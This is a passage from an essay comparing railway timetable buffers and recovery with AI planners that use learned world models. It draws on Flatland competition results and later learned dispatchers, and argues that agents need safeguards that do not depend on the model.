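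The driver with the old map can have the same problem. Suppose the car has fuel for 40 minutes and the driver has heard a rumour that the bridge is closed. If it is closed, driving there, turning back and taking the high street would take 44 minutes, and the car would run out of fuel on the way. Taking the high street from the start takes 26 minutes whether or not the rumour is true. Checking the bridge is therefore a bad experiment here, though it would be a reasonable one with a full tank.

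An AI planner normally uses its world model to work out whether it can get back from a state, so a missing constraint can make a dead end look recoverable. Railway planners avoid much of this difficulty because they know which moves are hard to undo. For example, a train can wait at a platform for an hour and still leave, but two trains that meet head-on along a single track may block each other until one reverses.

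### Trains that break down in Flatland

Flatland is a simulator in which AI planners deal with railway disturbances. Mohanty, Nygren and colleagues (2020), in *Flatland-RL*, explain that SBB already had a detailed physical simulator, but experiments with it were too slow. They therefore built a simpler world where researchers could try out ideas before applying them to the detailed one. Trains move on a grid and can turn round only at dead ends. They also break down at random, with a set probability and range of durations. A train can't enter an occupied cell, so a bad plan leads to delay or deadlock rather than a crash.

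The winning entry in the 2020 Flatland competition first planned as if no train would break down. *Scalable Rail Planning and Replanning* (Li, Chen and colleagues) describes two ways to repair the plan after a breakdown. The simpler one stops trains where needed to keep them passing over each piece of track in the planned order, which prevents deadlock without a new search. This can delay trains needlessly, so the other method searches for new paths for the trains due to follow the broken-down train through a switch or crossing. The search runs for at most 10 seconds. The limit matters because trains keep moving during the calculation and soon make its answer out of date, as *Planning vs Re-scheduling*, a post on the competition's forum, points out.

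The final system scored 297.5, compared with 214.2 for the best entry based on reinforcement learning. An early version with only the simple repair scored 282.6. Adding the 10-second replanning to a later version raised its score from 289.1 to 291.9. A nominal plan with very limited repair can therefore work well when the planner knows all the rules and what kind of disturbance to expect.

Learned dispatchers have since improved. In *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations*, Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to decide when each train should depart and another to choose its route. They tested the pair on 50 random cases at each of five traffic levels, from 7 to 80 trains. With 7 or 10 trains, the 2020 winner's planning method got the most trains to their destinations. The learned policies outperformed the other methods in heavy traffic, although only about half of the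 80 trains arrived. At most 5% deadlocked, and many of the other trains that didn't arrive never departed.

This doesn't overturn the 2020 result, because Castagna and colleagues made every train run at full speed, which put about 64 of the 80 trains on the move at once instead of 46. The older methods had been designed for mixed speeds. The larger tests were difficult mainly because of congestion. Breakdowns occurred roughly once every 90 time steps with either 10 or 80 trains, because each train's probability of breaking down fell as the number of trains rose.

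Holding trains back avoided deadlocks because departure is hard to undo in Flatland. A train that hasn't left can wait or not run at all, but a train on the track may block others permanently. An AI planner could apply the same idea by delaying actions it can't reverse. The policy got only half the trains to their destinations, which a real railway would hardly accept, but the tests were deliberately crowded.

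Some Flatland systems also use learned world models. Egorov and Shpilman (2022) introduced MAMBA, which trains agents on runs generated by its world model and needs far fewer interactions with the simulator than methods without one. In *Imitation-Guided World Models for Multi-agent Train Rescheduling*, Bourgeat, Legrain and Cappart (2026) trained a policy to imitate an expert solver, then improved it with a world model. The resulting policy outperformed MAMBA by up to 23% on difficult cases. That figure measures rescheduling performance and doesn't show whether the policy exploited errors in the world model.

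No published experiment seems to apply recoverable robustness to a learned world model. *Exact Methods for Solving k-Delete Recoverable Robust 0-1 Problems Under Budgeted Uncertainty* lists applications with explicit constraints, such as choosing sites for facilities or packing items under a weight limit. Flatland would be a good place to test the method with a learned model. Researchers could learn a world model from recorded runs, use it to choose a plan and a repair with a fixed budget, and count how often the repair stays within the budget in the real simulator. Egli (2026), in *Flatland-rl*, announced a new competition on rescheduling under random disturbances, which could provide cases for this test.

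### Where the comparison with railways fails

Disturbances such as jammed doors don't come from an optimizer exploiting weaknesses in its model, so Kroon and colleagues could measure them under the old timetable and use them to design a new one. An AI planner's search favours plans that its model overrates, so the model's past errors on ordinary plans are a poor guide to its error on the chosen plan. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* calculated that, for the cart, only 1.9% of the exploited planner's queries to its model fall in the region where the acceptance test gives a provable guarantee.

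This is a strong objection to using ordinary test data to set buffers or simulate disturbances. It is weaker against a detailed check, which examines the plan the search chose. The contrast with railways isn't absolute, since a timetable with fewer trains can make each train more crowded and its stops longer.

Railways also run the same plan every day. They can spend months preparing a timetable, try it for eight weeks and move a minute of buffer if trains keep arriving late. Many AI plans run only once, so developers can't adjust the buffer after a plan fails. But the same world model may produce thousands of different plans, and its errors can recur in many of them, as the missing wall did for the cart. It therefore makes more sense to record AI planners' failures by model and type of task than by plan.

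Perhaps the most important difference is that a railway doesn't rely on its timetable for safety. If the timetable sends two trains into the same block, a signal stops one of them, and the mistake causes only a delay. A recovery budget in minutes makes sense because the signals prevent the worst outcomes. Flatland's rules provide similar protection. A robot arm or a software agent may have none, so a missing constraint could lead to a broken part or a deleted file. Before its developers could treat most planning errors as delays, they would need to add protection that doesn't depend on the world model, such as a limit on force or a backup before every deletion.
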